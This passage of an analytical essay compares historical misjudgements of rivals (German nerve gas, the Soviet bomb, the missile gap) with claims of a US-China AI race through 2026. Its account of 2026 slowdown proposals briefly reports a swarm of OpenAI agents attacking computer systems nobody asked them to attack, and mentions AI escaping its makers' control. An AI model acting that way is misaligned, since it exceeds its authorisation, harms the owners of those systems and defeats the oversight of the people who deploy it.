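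In a better-known version, from the chemist Dinan (2015), Ambros also told Hitler that Allied scientists had published nothing since 1939 on the chemistry of phosphorus insecticides, which are related to tabun. Dinan credits this to the memoirs of Albert Speer, who was at the meeting, and dates the meeting to the fall of 1943. Ambros dated it to May and didn't mention journals in his account. HistoryNet's *Merciful Lie?*, which draws on both Speer and Dinan, doesn't mention them either. The story may be true, but there is little evidence for it.

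The Allies did not have tabun, and according to Dinan they didn't know it existed. *Nerve Gas* (1942), published that June in the US War Department's Tactical and Technical Trends, relayed unconfirmed reports of a German "nerve gas" and commented that American chemists knew of no practicable agent of that kind. The reports were wrong that Germany had used the gas in Russia, but the chemists were assuming that their German counterparts knew no more than they did.

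Dinan suspects that Ambros lied to Hitler. He searched the chemical literature from 1896 to 1912 and found no mention of tabun, and the company's patent was secret, as Ambros must have known. If so, this was not an intelligence error. But the evidence comes from Ambros and Speer, who both stood trial at Nuremberg and had good reason to want to be remembered as the men who talked Hitler out of gas warfare. Ambros also testified that Hitler hadn't wanted to use gas, though some of the people around him did, so Ambros's advice may have changed little.

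### Flyorov and the missing papers

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov correctly inferred from a lack of published research that Western scientists were secretly working on an atomic bomb. Two years earlier, he and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered that uranium nuclei occasionally split without a neutron hitting them. According to Scientific Russia's anniversary notice, *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he was serving as a lieutenant when he came across recent foreign journals and noticed that articles on nuclear physics had disappeared. He wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb. The Nuclear Museum's *Georgy Flerov* quotes the letter and adds that Stalin may never have seen it, but doesn't mention the journals.

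Flyorov's inference was much better than the one attributed to Ambros because fission had been one of the busiest subjects in physics. If a field normally produces one paper in the period an analyst checks, the analyst will find none about 37 percent of the time by chance alone. If it normally produces twenty, the probability of finding none by chance is about two in a billion, so something must have stopped people from publishing. There had also been no American response to Flyorov's own discovery. The Soviet physicist Igor Golovin named this as one of the things that convinced the Soviets, according to a passage by Herbert York quoted on a bookseller's blog, JF Ptak Science Books.

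Even so, the journals' silence showed only that Americans thought fission worth hiding. It had begun in 1940, when Washington was spending very little on uranium. If Roosevelt had turned down the large program in June 1942, the journals would have published just as little on fission. Flyorov reasoned well but was also somewhat lucky. The Soviet government brought him back from the front in 1943, after its spies had confirmed the Western work.

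### Cherwell and the V-2

The British nearly talked themselves out of believing in the V-2 rocket. By June 1943 they had agents' reports, a secretly recorded conversation between two captured generals, and aerial photographs of large rocket-like objects at Peenemünde, the German test site on the Baltic. Cherwell still doubted that the rocket was a real weapon. At a meeting with Churchill on 29 June he suggested that it might be a hoax to draw attention away from something else, such as a pilotless aircraft. R. V. Jones, Cherwell's former student, argued that it was real. (Most accounts of the quarrel lean on Jones's memoir, in which Jones comes out well.)

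Churchill took the threat seriously enough to have Peenemünde bombed that August. The first V-2 hit London in September 1944, and the rockets killed about 2,700 people in Britain. Cherwell was right that the Germans were building a pilotless aircraft, the V-1, but they were also building the rocket.

His doubts were partly about a much larger rocket than the one the Germans were building. Some British experts thought it weighed 60 tons or more and carried up to 10 tons of explosive, but it actually weighed about 13 tons and carried about one. British rockets burned solid fuel, and the experts assumed the German rocket would too. A solid-fuel rocket with that range would have had to be enormous, but the German engineers used alcohol and liquid oxygen. Because the British overestimated the rocket's size, they underestimated the chance that it was real.

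### The Soviet bomb, four years early

After the war, American scientists, officers and officials agreed that the earliest probable date for a Soviet atomic bomb was 1953. The Soviets tested one on 29 August 1949, about four years after the war ended rather than the estimated minimum of eight.

The service that had judged Germany correctly did badly on the Soviet bomb, and Houghton mostly blames changes in its organization. Groves had controlled both the collection and the analysis of atomic intelligence, and he could persuade the people who had to act on a conclusion to accept it. The government then broke up his organization. Several agencies collected scraps of information about the Soviet program, analysts worked in different offices, and nobody hurried to rebuild the system because everyone thought they had years to do it.

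A low estimate of a rival's progress can go uncorrected because people see no need to check it. Fear of a German bomb led to the Alsos mission, which showed that the fear was mistaken. After 1945, confidence that the Soviets were far from a bomb removed the reason to investigate their progress.

Houghton rejects the common view that Soviet secrecy made it hopeless to predict when the Soviets would have a bomb, though he may underrate the secrecy a little. The Americans became sure about Germany only after they captured the Strasbourg papers, and their estimates before that were poor. They could not expect to capture Soviet papers the same way. On Houghton's account, the postwar analysts often had only the American and German experiences to go on. They put the date of the Soviet bomb far too late, while the estimates for Germany had been too early, which suggests that they thought much less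 of Soviet science.

The United States took about three years from Roosevelt's approval of the large program to its first test. A forecast of eight years from 1945 therefore meant that the Soviets would work at three-eighths of the American pace. They worked at about three-quarters of it. *Are you really in a race?*, an essay on the wartime bomb and the missile gap, attributes their speed to "immense espionage" inside the Manhattan Project, which was help that no German physicist had. After Hiroshima the Soviets also knew that a bomb would work, which the Germans in 1942 did not.

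### The missile gap forecasts

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced its first successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. In October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. By December American intelligence agencies thought the Soviet missile program had an extremely high priority and might be a crash program, according to *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a CIA history. The "missile gap" was the fear that the Soviets would soon have enough ICBMs to destroy American bombers on the ground. Daniel Ellsberg, who was an analyst at the RAND Corporation, an adviser to the Air Force, recalled that the forecast in 1958 was several hundred Soviet missiles by 1960 or 1961.

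The forecasts fell after August 1959, when a panel of outside experts under Laurence Hyland, of Hughes Aircraft, reviewed the Soviet missile tests. The panel had expected 20 to 30 new tests since the previous November but learned of only 15, and it concluded that the Soviets were working at a "deliberate" pace. It was sound to draw this conclusion from the small number of tests, since the Americans could detect most long-range ones. But the lowered forecasts were still much too high.

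| Date of estimate | Launchers in 1961, main estimate | Launchers in 1961, Air Force | Launchers in mid-1963, main estimate | Launchers in mid-1963, Air Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 185 | 350–450 | 640 |
| August 1960 | Between 50 and 200 | About 200 | 400 | 700 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | At least 120 | 150–300 | 550 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | About 50 | 75–125 | About 250 |
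| Actual number | 4 | | 91 | |

(The main figures for August 1960 are the CIA's, because the agencies could not agree on a common one. Their estimate carried 36 dissenting footnotes.)

The forecasters knew that the SS-6, the first Soviet ICBM, worked and that the Soviets kept testing it, and they assumed the Soviets would deploy it widely. But the SS-6 was huge, its supercold fuel could not stay in the missile for long, and each site needed enormous support facilities. American analysts later concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to build only a few and wait for a smaller missile. As with Germany, the Americans were right about what their rival could build but missed its decision to hold back.

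The analysts did have a warning. Roland Inlow and his CIA colleagues used information from American contractors to work out what a force of 500 missiles would require. Inlow's estimate was up to 500,000 construction workers and many factories. By April 1960 an interagency group had examined about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed only the test range. The analysts could explain the missing sites because U-2 spy planes had not photographed much of the country, but they couldn't explain why there was no trace of the workers. American experience helped them estimate what a large program needed, but it was poor evidence of whether the Soviets had one.

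### Bluff, budgets and satellites

Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, tried to keep the fear going. In February 1959 he announced that his country had "organized the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles", and that June two senior CIA analysts accepted it as fact. Bush had suspected German officials in 1942 of pretending to be weak, whereas Khrushchev was pretending to be strong, probably because his country had only four launchers. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the Americans and British, told them that the missile gap was a hoax.

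The Air Force consistently gave the highest long-range forecasts, and it stood to get the money for missiles and bombers. Bird and Bird's CIA study, *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, calls its exaggerations unsurprising for that reason. But the Army and Navy had a motive to estimate low, because a smaller threat meant less money for the Air Force. In the Truthdig interview *Daniel Ellsberg*, Ellsberg recalls hearing Air Force colleagues call the low figures "treasonous". The Army and Navy were closest in June 1961, when they put the Soviet force at "a few". Budgets explain fairly well why some estimates were higher than others, but not why they were all too high for 1963. Even the CIA, which was not buying missiles, forecast 400 for that year in August 1960.

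Analysts also drew political criticism when they adopted a better method. In January 1960 Defense Secretary Thomas Gates told Congress that there was no missile gap, because analysts now considered what the Soviets intended to build instead of what they could build. Senators treated this as a convenient change of method and grilled Allen Dulles, by then head of the CIA, about it for an afternoon.

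Satellite photographs ended most of the dispute. On 1 May 1960 the Soviets shot down a U-2 whose targets included two suspected ICBM sites, Plesetsk and Yur'ya. That August a satellite returned more usable pictures of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights combined. By September 1961 analysts had good coverage of more than half of the areas where missiles were most likely to be. They had positively identified three ICBM complexes, all still under construction, including one at Yoshkar-Ola that nobody had previously suspected.

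Satellite coverage of half the likely area was enough to rule out a big force. If the Soviets had 100 launchers in complexes of eight, the size analysts thought typical, they would have had about twelve complexes. A search of half the area would have had about a 1 in 4,000 chance of missing all twelve, assuming the Soviets had not favored the areas the satellites did not cover. It could easily have missed one or two, which is why the analysts' estimate went as high as 25 launchers.

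The Air Force dissented and kept its estimate at about 50. One of its four reasons was that the Soviet Union's "current aggressive foreign policy" indicated a substantial force. But Khrushchev was pursuing that policy with almost no long-range missiles.

### Did the Soviets have four missiles?

Ellsberg says that in September 1961 he learned, through a breach of security, that the Soviets had just four ICBMs. His book *The Doomsday Machine* places all four at Plesetsk. *Are you really in a race?* quotes that passage and attributes it to the estimate of June 1961. Long before the book, The American Prospect (1994) described an estimate from later in 1961 as showing only four missiles at Plesetsk.

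No such figure appears in either estimate's published force levels. The June 1961 estimate's main figure was 50 to 100 launchers. That September, the CIA called this "probably too high" in a memorandum that the US State Department has published. The revised estimate, the State Department's declassified *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961), gives 10 to 25. It lists Plesetsk as possibly having "as few as two" launchers, or four or more, though none had been confirmed. The Navy's intelligence chief doubted that Plesetsk was an ICBM site at all.

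Four is nevertheless the right number. Parkinson and Potter give it as the count of actual launchers in mid-1961, based on later analysis of the whole Soviet program. Ellsberg may have heard a figure that never reached the formal estimate, or he may have merged what he learned in 1961 with what came out afterwards. Either way, his account makes the news sound more exact than it was. He also remembers the earlier CIA figure as about 120, above the top of the June range. The drop in the estimate from 50–100 to 10–25 was still large enough to support his main point, that the Soviets had passed up their best chance to threaten a disarming attack.

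The correction changed American plans less than one might expect. Ellsberg cites the intelligence official Raymond Garthoff, who took part in a review of what the new estimates meant. Participants considered whether planned American forces were still adequate, but nobody asked whether they were too large. By Ellsberg's account, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara thought he could justify about 400 of the new Minuteman missiles, but settled on 1,000 because he feared a revolt in Congress.

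### How far four cases go

Of the four cases, only the missile gap was clearly an overestimate. The Soviet bomb was underestimated. The V-2 was underestimated judging by Cherwell's doubts, but overestimated judging by the rocket's supposed weight. Ambros overestimated the Allies only if he believed what he told Hitler. Even if all four had clearly been overestimates, that would happen by chance one time in sixteen if overestimates and underestimates were equally likely.

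The surprise of the Soviet bomb in 1949 is enough to refute the idea that a rival is always further behind than people fear. These cases can't show how often estimates err in each direction, because people remember them for having gone badly wrong. *Are you really in a race?* adds the "bomber gap" of the mid-1950s, when Americans estimated that the Soviets had hundreds of long-range bombers, though they had about 30 of the main type in 1956. It also adds the Soviet biological weapons program of the 1970s, which grew partly out of a false belief that the United States was cheating on the treaty banning such weapons. These are good examples, but the essay gathers overestimates because it is about mistaken races, and someone writing about surprise attacks would gather underestimates instead.

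The successive missile forecasts also add little to the sample, because nearly all of them assumed that the Soviets would deploy the SS-6. A fair test would take every estimate an agency made over some period, including the unremarkable, accurate ones, and compare each with what the rival turned out to have, as Ruggles and Brodie did for German factories. The roughly 200 documents the CIA has released on the missile gap could be a starting point, but the result would mainly show how one country misjudged one rival's missiles.

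## The claim that the United States and China are racing, 2018 to 2026

In July 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to make China the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030, and Americans soon began to describe AI as a race between the two countries. Two Cambridge researchers, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, objected in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They agreed that companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and that governments were announcing big ambitions, but they thought that talk of a race was dangerous even if there was no race. Developers who think they are racing have a reason to cut corners on safety, and governments that think so are more likely to end up in a conflict. If there was a real race, the winner would also have a great deal of power over everyone else.

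### Belfield's argument from the wartime case

Haydn Belfield, who also worked at Cambridge, took up the worry in 2022 in *Are you really in a race?*, written for people concerned about the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work as well as a person can. He feared that they would someday convince themselves that a reckless rival, most likely China, was about to build it first, and would call for an American sprint. If the rival wasn't racing, their advice would mainly speed up the technology they were afraid of.

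Belfield's two examples were Leo Szilard, who feared a German bomb, and Daniel Ellsberg, who feared a Soviet lead in missiles. The missile analysts at RAND worked seventy-hour weeks and felt they understood the danger better than the president. Ellsberg and a young colleague didn't join the pension plan because they didn't expect to live long enough to collect. Belfield had heard people who worked on AI risk say the same thing about their pensions. He concluded that the RAND analysts had misjudged their rival despite being clever, sincere and frightened, but he didn't conclude that the people working on AI risk were wrong about AI.

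He drew three lessons:

- Make sure you are in a race. Before anyone calls for a sprint, they should be highly confident that a rival is already in one. He suggested watching whether top researchers stop publishing, where the computing capacity is, and what governments spend.
- Be careful about secrecy, because officials can use it to keep a mistaken belief alive. He cited Joseph Rotblat, who could not tell his colleagues at Los Alamos why he was leaving.
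- Scientists shouldn't give up their power easily. A sprint needs experts to argue for it and to carry it out, and they can decline to do either.

In the essay, Belfield also predicted that people would start calling for a sprint once they thought the rival had more than a 10 percent chance of reaching AGI first. He did not recommend that threshold, which is far below the confidence he asked for. Suppose a rival would have a 60 percent chance of being first if it were sprinting and a 2 percent chance if it were not. Someone who thinks there is only a 14 percent chance that the rival is sprinting would then put its chance of being first at 10 percent.

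Some of his history is shaky. He repeats the story that Hitler decided against a bomb in June 1942. He also thinks the scientists' advocacy brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade, which gives too little weight to the British findings of 1941. Neither point undermines his main claim that the Americans were sprinting to build a bomb while Germany was not.

### The replies

In a comment, a reader named Christian accused Belfield of judging in hindsight. In 1939 nobody could rule out that a murderous dictatorship would build nuclear weapons first, and Christian thought the scientists and the government had made the right choice given what they knew. He argued that when one is very unsure about an enemy, it is sensible to weigh the possible outcomes, and that skepticism isn't automatically the safe choice.

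The disagreement can be framed as a comparison of harms. Let p be the probability that the rival is sprinting, B the harm that one's own sprint would prevent if it is, and C the harm that the sprint does either way. Sprinting is worthwhile if p × B is greater than C, or equivalently if p is greater than C ÷ B. In 1940 B was enormous, and the first steps cost a few thousand dollars, so a small chance of a German bomb was enough to justify them. For AI, C includes the chance that haste leads to an irreversible accident. If C is half of B, a sprint is worthwhile only if the rival is more than 50 percent likely to be sprinting. So someone can think that Szilard was right in 1939 and still ask for much better evidence that China is sprinting.

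Belfield agreed with Christian about the early years and had already written that the scientists were "arguably right, ex ante". He answered that accurate information would have been very useful in 1942 or 1943, and that when it arrived, in 1944 for the bomb and 1961 for the missiles, the Americans kept building. Another reader described the lesson as a duty to keep checking whether the race is still on. This fits the wartime record better than Belfield's wording, because the fear of 1940 was reasonable and the trouble came from not revising it.

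A reader named Stefan objected to the choice of cases. Belfield had drawn his lessons from two overestimates, and had mentioned only in passing that Americans had expected the Soviet bomb much later than it came. Two chosen cases can't show that people generally overestimate their rivals. Belfield fully agreed. He said he hadn't set out to show a pattern, only to give machine-learning researchers a memorable story, so that someone would stop and ask, "wait am I in an Ellsberg situation?" He suspected that overestimates were more common, because people are cautious and armed forces gain money from threats, but he called it an open question.

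Stefan's objection still limits what anyone can conclude from the essay. A cautionary tale is a good reason to check whether China is racing, but it is not evidence that China isn't racing.

A reader named Rohin questioned the lesson about power, arguing that the scientists had used their power very effectively, but for the wrong goal because they were mistaken about the facts. Belfield replied that scientists shouldn't join the advocacy merely because a race seems inevitable, and that they don't have to stay in a program once they learn that the race isn't real. He added that Oppenheimer, Conant, Fermi and Bethe all opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949, lost the argument, and kept working in the program.

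### The case for racing

Calls for an AI sprint came within two years of Belfield's essay. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He argued that AI far more capable than people would give whoever had it a decisive military advantage, and he titled one chapter "The Free World Must Prevail". He expected the American government to take over the work by 2027 or 2028 in what he called "The Project". He also argued that racing would help safety, because a lead of two years rather than two months would give a country time to slow down at the dangerous moment.

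Aschenbrenner thought China's leaders had not yet grasped the importance of AGI. He expected that once they did, they would make an extraordinary effort, stealing from poorly guarded American laboratories and building power stations and data centers faster than the Americans could. This was a forecast of Chinese intentions, and he didn't claim that a sprint had already begun. Like the case Frisch and Peierls made in 1940, the forecast justifies starting early against any capable rival. But failing to find a sprint would not count against it, because a sprint could always begin later.

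In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended above all that Congress fund "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commissioners also wanted the secretary of defense to give AI the highest priority rating for materials, as Vannevar Bush had wanted for uranium. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner, told Reuters that China was racing toward AGI, but the commission's report contained little evidence that the Chinese government was doing so.

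The Trump administration adopted the language of a race but did not start a crash program to build AGI. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*, opens with the statement that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. The measures listed in *2025 AI Action Plan*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws, mostly clear the way for private companies, for example by removing regulations, building infrastructure and making more chips in the United States. That November Trump ordered the Department of Energy to start the Genesis Mission, a platform for using AI in scientific research, which he compared to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition.

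Companies had also been making the claim. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article based on research that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, describes newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings in which technology executives warned of a race with China. In an essay against safety regulation, the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". Andreessen invests in AI companies and opposes regulation, so he has an obvious stake in the claim, as Compton had in the American bomb program.

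Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also thinks the United States must stay ahead, but it wants export controls more than a crash program. It holds that "democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead" and that they already have a substantial lead in compute, so their main task is to avoid giving it up. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for the company, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Anthropic also has a stake in these controls because they hold back its Chinese competitors.

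American officials were still describing AI as a contest with China in the autumn of 2026. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026) reports that on 13 September Trump said the United States was "leading China in AI" and that he wanted to keep it that way. Two days later Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, said that a moratorium would cost the country its edge. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, told an audience in New York on 10 November that the two countries would go on competing while they worked to reduce shared risks.

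These are statements about American aims and the American lead. None of them contains evidence about what the Chinese leadership has decided.

### What is known of Chinese intentions

China publishes a good deal about its goals for AI, more than Germany published about its nuclear goals in 1942. In April 2023 the Politburo, the small group that leads the Communist Party, said that the country should attach importance to "tongyong" AI. The word can mean "general", as in AGI, or "general-purpose", as in a chatbot that handles many tasks, so the statement alone doesn't show that the leaders had AGI in mind.

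The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is clearer, because its targets are for adoption. It aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 percent use by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030, in industry, health care, government and elsewhere, and it sets no date for AGI. When Xi Jinping led a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025, he asked for self-reliance and an emphasis on applications. But he also called for the "whole-nation system", the party's name for concentrating the country's resources on one goal, which it associates with China's own atomic bomb. Analysts can therefore quote the session selectively to support or dispute the claim that China is sprinting.

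The heads of several Chinese companies say that they want AGI. Liang Wenfeng, who founded the AI company DeepSeek, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that AGI was his goal and that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, went further and named artificial superintelligence as the final aim. These statements are good evidence of what the laboratories are trying to do but poorer evidence of the state's aims, for the same reason that Heisenberg's interest in uranium was poor evidence of what Speer would fund.

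Spending is harder to interpret. By Belfield's measure, a sprint takes about 0.4 percent of a country's output in its peak year, which for China would be around 560 billion yuan. The national AI fund that the government set up in early 2025 had 60 billion yuan, and the government's largest semiconductor fund, from 2024, had 344 billion, both to be spent over several years. But Bank of America's analysts estimated in mid-2025 that all levels of Chinese government together would put about 400 billion yuan into AI that year, mostly for data centers and related equipment. That is nearly 0.3 percent of output, close to the scale of the Manhattan Project, although it pays for many separate local projects and not a single effort to build one thing.

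Beijing also started to guard its AI technology. In October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Technology that companies have already released openly would be exempt, and new open-source exports would get simpler licensing.

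The Chinese draft deserves about the same weight as Germany's halt to sales of Czech uranium in 1939. It shows that Beijing, like Washington, considers AI strategically valuable. But its exemption lets companies give their models away easily, which a government running a secret crash program would probably not allow, so the exemption counts slightly against a state sprint. If Beijing removed it, that would be a much more worrying sign than the draft.

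People who study China mostly describe its AI effort as having several aims. A speaker in the podcast episode *China's Not the Problem. We Are* says American companies are making a huge bet on reaching AGI soon, while China is "running multiple races", one of which is to keep pace with American models. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has long argued that China is better at producing new technology than at spreading it through the economy, and China's AI Plus plan is much like what a government that agreed with him would write.

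William Hannas and colleagues at Georgetown University read the evidence differently. In a 2025 study of Chinese scientific writing, they found that leading Chinese researchers want AGI, but that many doubt large language models (the kind behind ChatGPT) will get there alone, and that the state also supports other approaches. If they are right, an American who looks only for a Chinese copy of OpenAI could miss part of the effort. This concern resembles Groves's worry about a German shortcut, but it is based on published papers rather than speculation.

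### Research, competition and a state sprint

Much of the quarrel over whether there is a race comes from using one word for three activities.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Research aimed at AGI | Several companies name it as their goal | Several companies name it as their goal |
| Commercial competition | Intense, with enormous private investment | Intense, with many cheap open-weight models |
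| State sprint toward AGI | A commission recommended one in 2024, but the government has relied on companies | No public evidence of one, though the state spends heavily on chips, data centers and adoption |

Research and commercial competition are plainly under way in both countries. China is racing in the sense that Chinese companies are trying to match American ones. But there is only weak public evidence that the Chinese state has decided to reach AGI first whatever it takes, which is the claim that would justify a Manhattan Project.

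Belfield's spending threshold no longer distinguishes a government sprint from commercial investment in the United States. His 0.4 percent came to about $84 billion a year in 2022, and American technology companies now invest several times that each year, mostly in data centers. A Chinese analyst who applied the test would conclude that the United States was sprinting, and would be right about the pace, even though the White House has no project to build AGI.

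The wartime comparison is also less exact because private companies are driving the American sprint. The German army could end its bomb program with one decision because it was paying for it. If Beijing decided that AGI wasn't worth pursuing, Alibaba and DeepSeek would probably keep improving their models because customers want better ones, unless the government stopped them. Finding that the Chinese state isn't sprinting would therefore be less reassuring than the same finding about Germany was.

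### How Chinese writers see American aims

Most Chinese comment available in English comes from official spokesmen or state media, so it is better evidence of what Beijing wants foreigners to hear than of what its leaders believe. It is very consistent. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, quotes experts who think Americans on both sides of the debate over slowing AI want to contain China and keep American dominance. Xi made a related complaint in his keynote to China's World AI Conference in 2026. He warned against "overstretching the national security concept" (Cognitive Revolution, *Nathan Goes to China #3*), a phrase Chinese officials regularly use about American chip controls.

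Global Times also questions American sincerity. Its *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) points out that the companies calling for a slowdown were meanwhile buying more computing power, preparing to sell shares and launching new models, and concludes that their real motive is to keep their hold on the market.

The first of these readings is partly right. American officials and the leading companies say they want to stay ahead of China. The inference about secret motives is weaker, because an executive can both fear an accident and want to beat a competitor, which would produce the behavior Global Times describes. Americans make the same kind of inference when they treat Chinese calls for cooperation as a trick to catch up.

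Official wording can mislead readers in both countries. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold regular talks and set up a channel for warning each other of incidents. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's State Council described the same agreement in nearly the same words but called it an "AI Dialogue". Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and had renamed it "super intelligence". A Chinese analyst who took the American name literally might conclude that the United States had officially declared a goal of superhuman AI, much as an American might read "tongyong" as a commitment to AGI.

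### Whether a mistaken claim can start a race

Suppose the Americans wrongly believe that China is in a sprint. They speed up their own work and restrict chip exports. The Chinese conclude from this that the Americans want a decisive advantage, and they spend heavily on chips and models. The Americans take the spending as proof that they were right. Political scientists call this the security dilemma, in which one country's efforts to make itself safer frighten another into doing the same.

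Belfield's clearest example of a false belief contributing to a real program is the Soviet biological weapons effort of the 1970s, the largest in history. The Soviets believed that the United States still had a biological weapons program, but Nixon had ended it in 1969. A reader added that Japan's program supposedly began after the Japanese read Western calls to ban germ warfare and assumed that the writers' countries were working on it.

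The wartime bomb is a less straightforward example. The American rush to build it didn't provoke a German one, because the Germans didn't know about it, but it did help provoke a Soviet one after Soviet spies found out. A mistaken race claim can start a race only if the rival sees its effects, and Americans talk about an AI race in speeches, advertisements and hearings that anyone in Beijing can read.

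After the United States restricted exports of advanced chips in October 2022, China created its largest semiconductor fund yet and its leaders put more stress on self-reliance. But China had set up its first national chip fund in 2014 and had wanted its own chip industry long before that. The export controls probably made that goal more urgent and made Chinese companies more willing to buy Chinese chips.

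Even those who think the race is real disagree about its dangers. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from the University of Pennsylvania, includes scholars who disagree about whether the greatest risk lies in the competition itself or in the ambiguous period before AGI, when neither side can tell how close the other is. That uncertainty is dangerous because a government that can't see its rival's progress may assume the worst and act on it.

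### The 2026 proposals to slow down

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort to control the pace of AI development. The subject reached a much wider public on 8 September, when Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. According to *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026), he accused OpenAI and Anthropic of racing toward self-improving superintelligence and gambling with people's lives.

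Four days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, limits that companies in democratic countries would agree on with their governments' help, and then an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favorably.

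In Amodei's plan, China is the reason not to slow down too much. He wrote that coordinated pacing could give developers time without sacrificing the American lead, and he asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejected a full pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He had been warier of the comparison in 2017, when he said that technology races could raise the risk of safety catastrophes.

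The arithmetic of a lead makes this difficult. Suppose American companies are six months ahead and cut their speed in half, while Chinese companies carry on as before. After twelve months the Americans have done six months' work and the lead is gone. They have bought six months of extra time, which is exactly what the lead was worth, and the result is the same for any amount of slowing. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, and most current estimates of the lead are well under a year. So he needs either a Chinese slowdown or chip controls strong enough to make the lead grow. (If Chinese companies depend heavily on copying American advances, an American slowdown would also slow them somewhat, which would help him.)

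The two remedies work against each other. Beijing's commerce ministry dismissed Amodei's first essay within two days, and Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, points to the passages on chips and smuggling. A Chinese official reading the essay would find both an offer to slow down together and a request to keep China behind. Amodei thinks the United States can do both, and the September agreement is some evidence for his view, since Beijing signed it while the chip controls were in force. But slowing down might make either country lose its position, which warning each other about accidents would not do.

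Neither government wanted to go further. Trump posted on 14 September that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president, and on the same day China's foreign ministry called the American discussion "fear-mongering", according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026). Altman had tried to flatter Trump and Xi by suggesting that a deal could win them the Nobel Peace Prize. At the end of the month Trump signed a voluntary accord with six AI companies on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

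Chinese advisers haven't changed their position either. At a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December, Gao Wen, who sits on the national committee that advises the government on AI strategy, said that "development is paramount" and that China should not restrict it "simply because of one concern or another". *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal 2026) adds that Gao wanted regulation to concentrate on making systems trustworthy. His remarks support the view that China won't slow down on its own, but they don't show that it is sprinting, because a country that is behind and wants the economic benefits would take the same position.

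Some American critics attacked the plan from the other side. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition was dangerous but didn't think the industry should police itself, least of all under the guidance of a company that was winning. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepted that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he found the claim that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger "more asserted than demonstrated", and asked how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances matter too.

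He also found a contradiction in Amodei's essay. If AI is powerful enough to decide who dominates the world, and also likely to escape its makers' control, it isn't clear that the winner would be in charge. Amodei would presumably answer that it matters who is ahead because only careful developers can keep control. That answer works only if the leader uses its lead to be careful, which Aschenbrenner also assumed. The Americans didn't slow down when they found that they had no rival in the race for the atomic bomb, though they still had a war with Japan to finish.

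Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes how Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, has opposed Amodei on China and open models all year. Nvidia makes money by selling chips, so export controls hurt its interests as clearly as they serve Anthropic's. Nobody prominent in the argument both knows Chinese AI well and has no stake in the answer.

Talks between the two governments may do more to improve each side's evidence about the other than to slow development. Bessent said in November that the two sides expected to exchange their methods for testing advanced models before release, and *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that they made no commitment to slow development. Even a modest exchange would tell each government something about how the other's laboratories work. In 1943 Furman had to look for similar information about German laboratories in university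 timetables, intercepted gossip and river water.

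## Estimates of how far behind Chinese AI is, 2025 to 2026

In May 2024 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, estimated that the United States led China in AI by two or three years. Eight months later DeepSeek, a Chinese company that few Americans had heard of, released a model about as good at mathematics and programming as the best one OpenAI was selling. Researchers have since measured the lead many times, usually in months, by testing the models that Chinese companies release.

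### The DeepSeek shock

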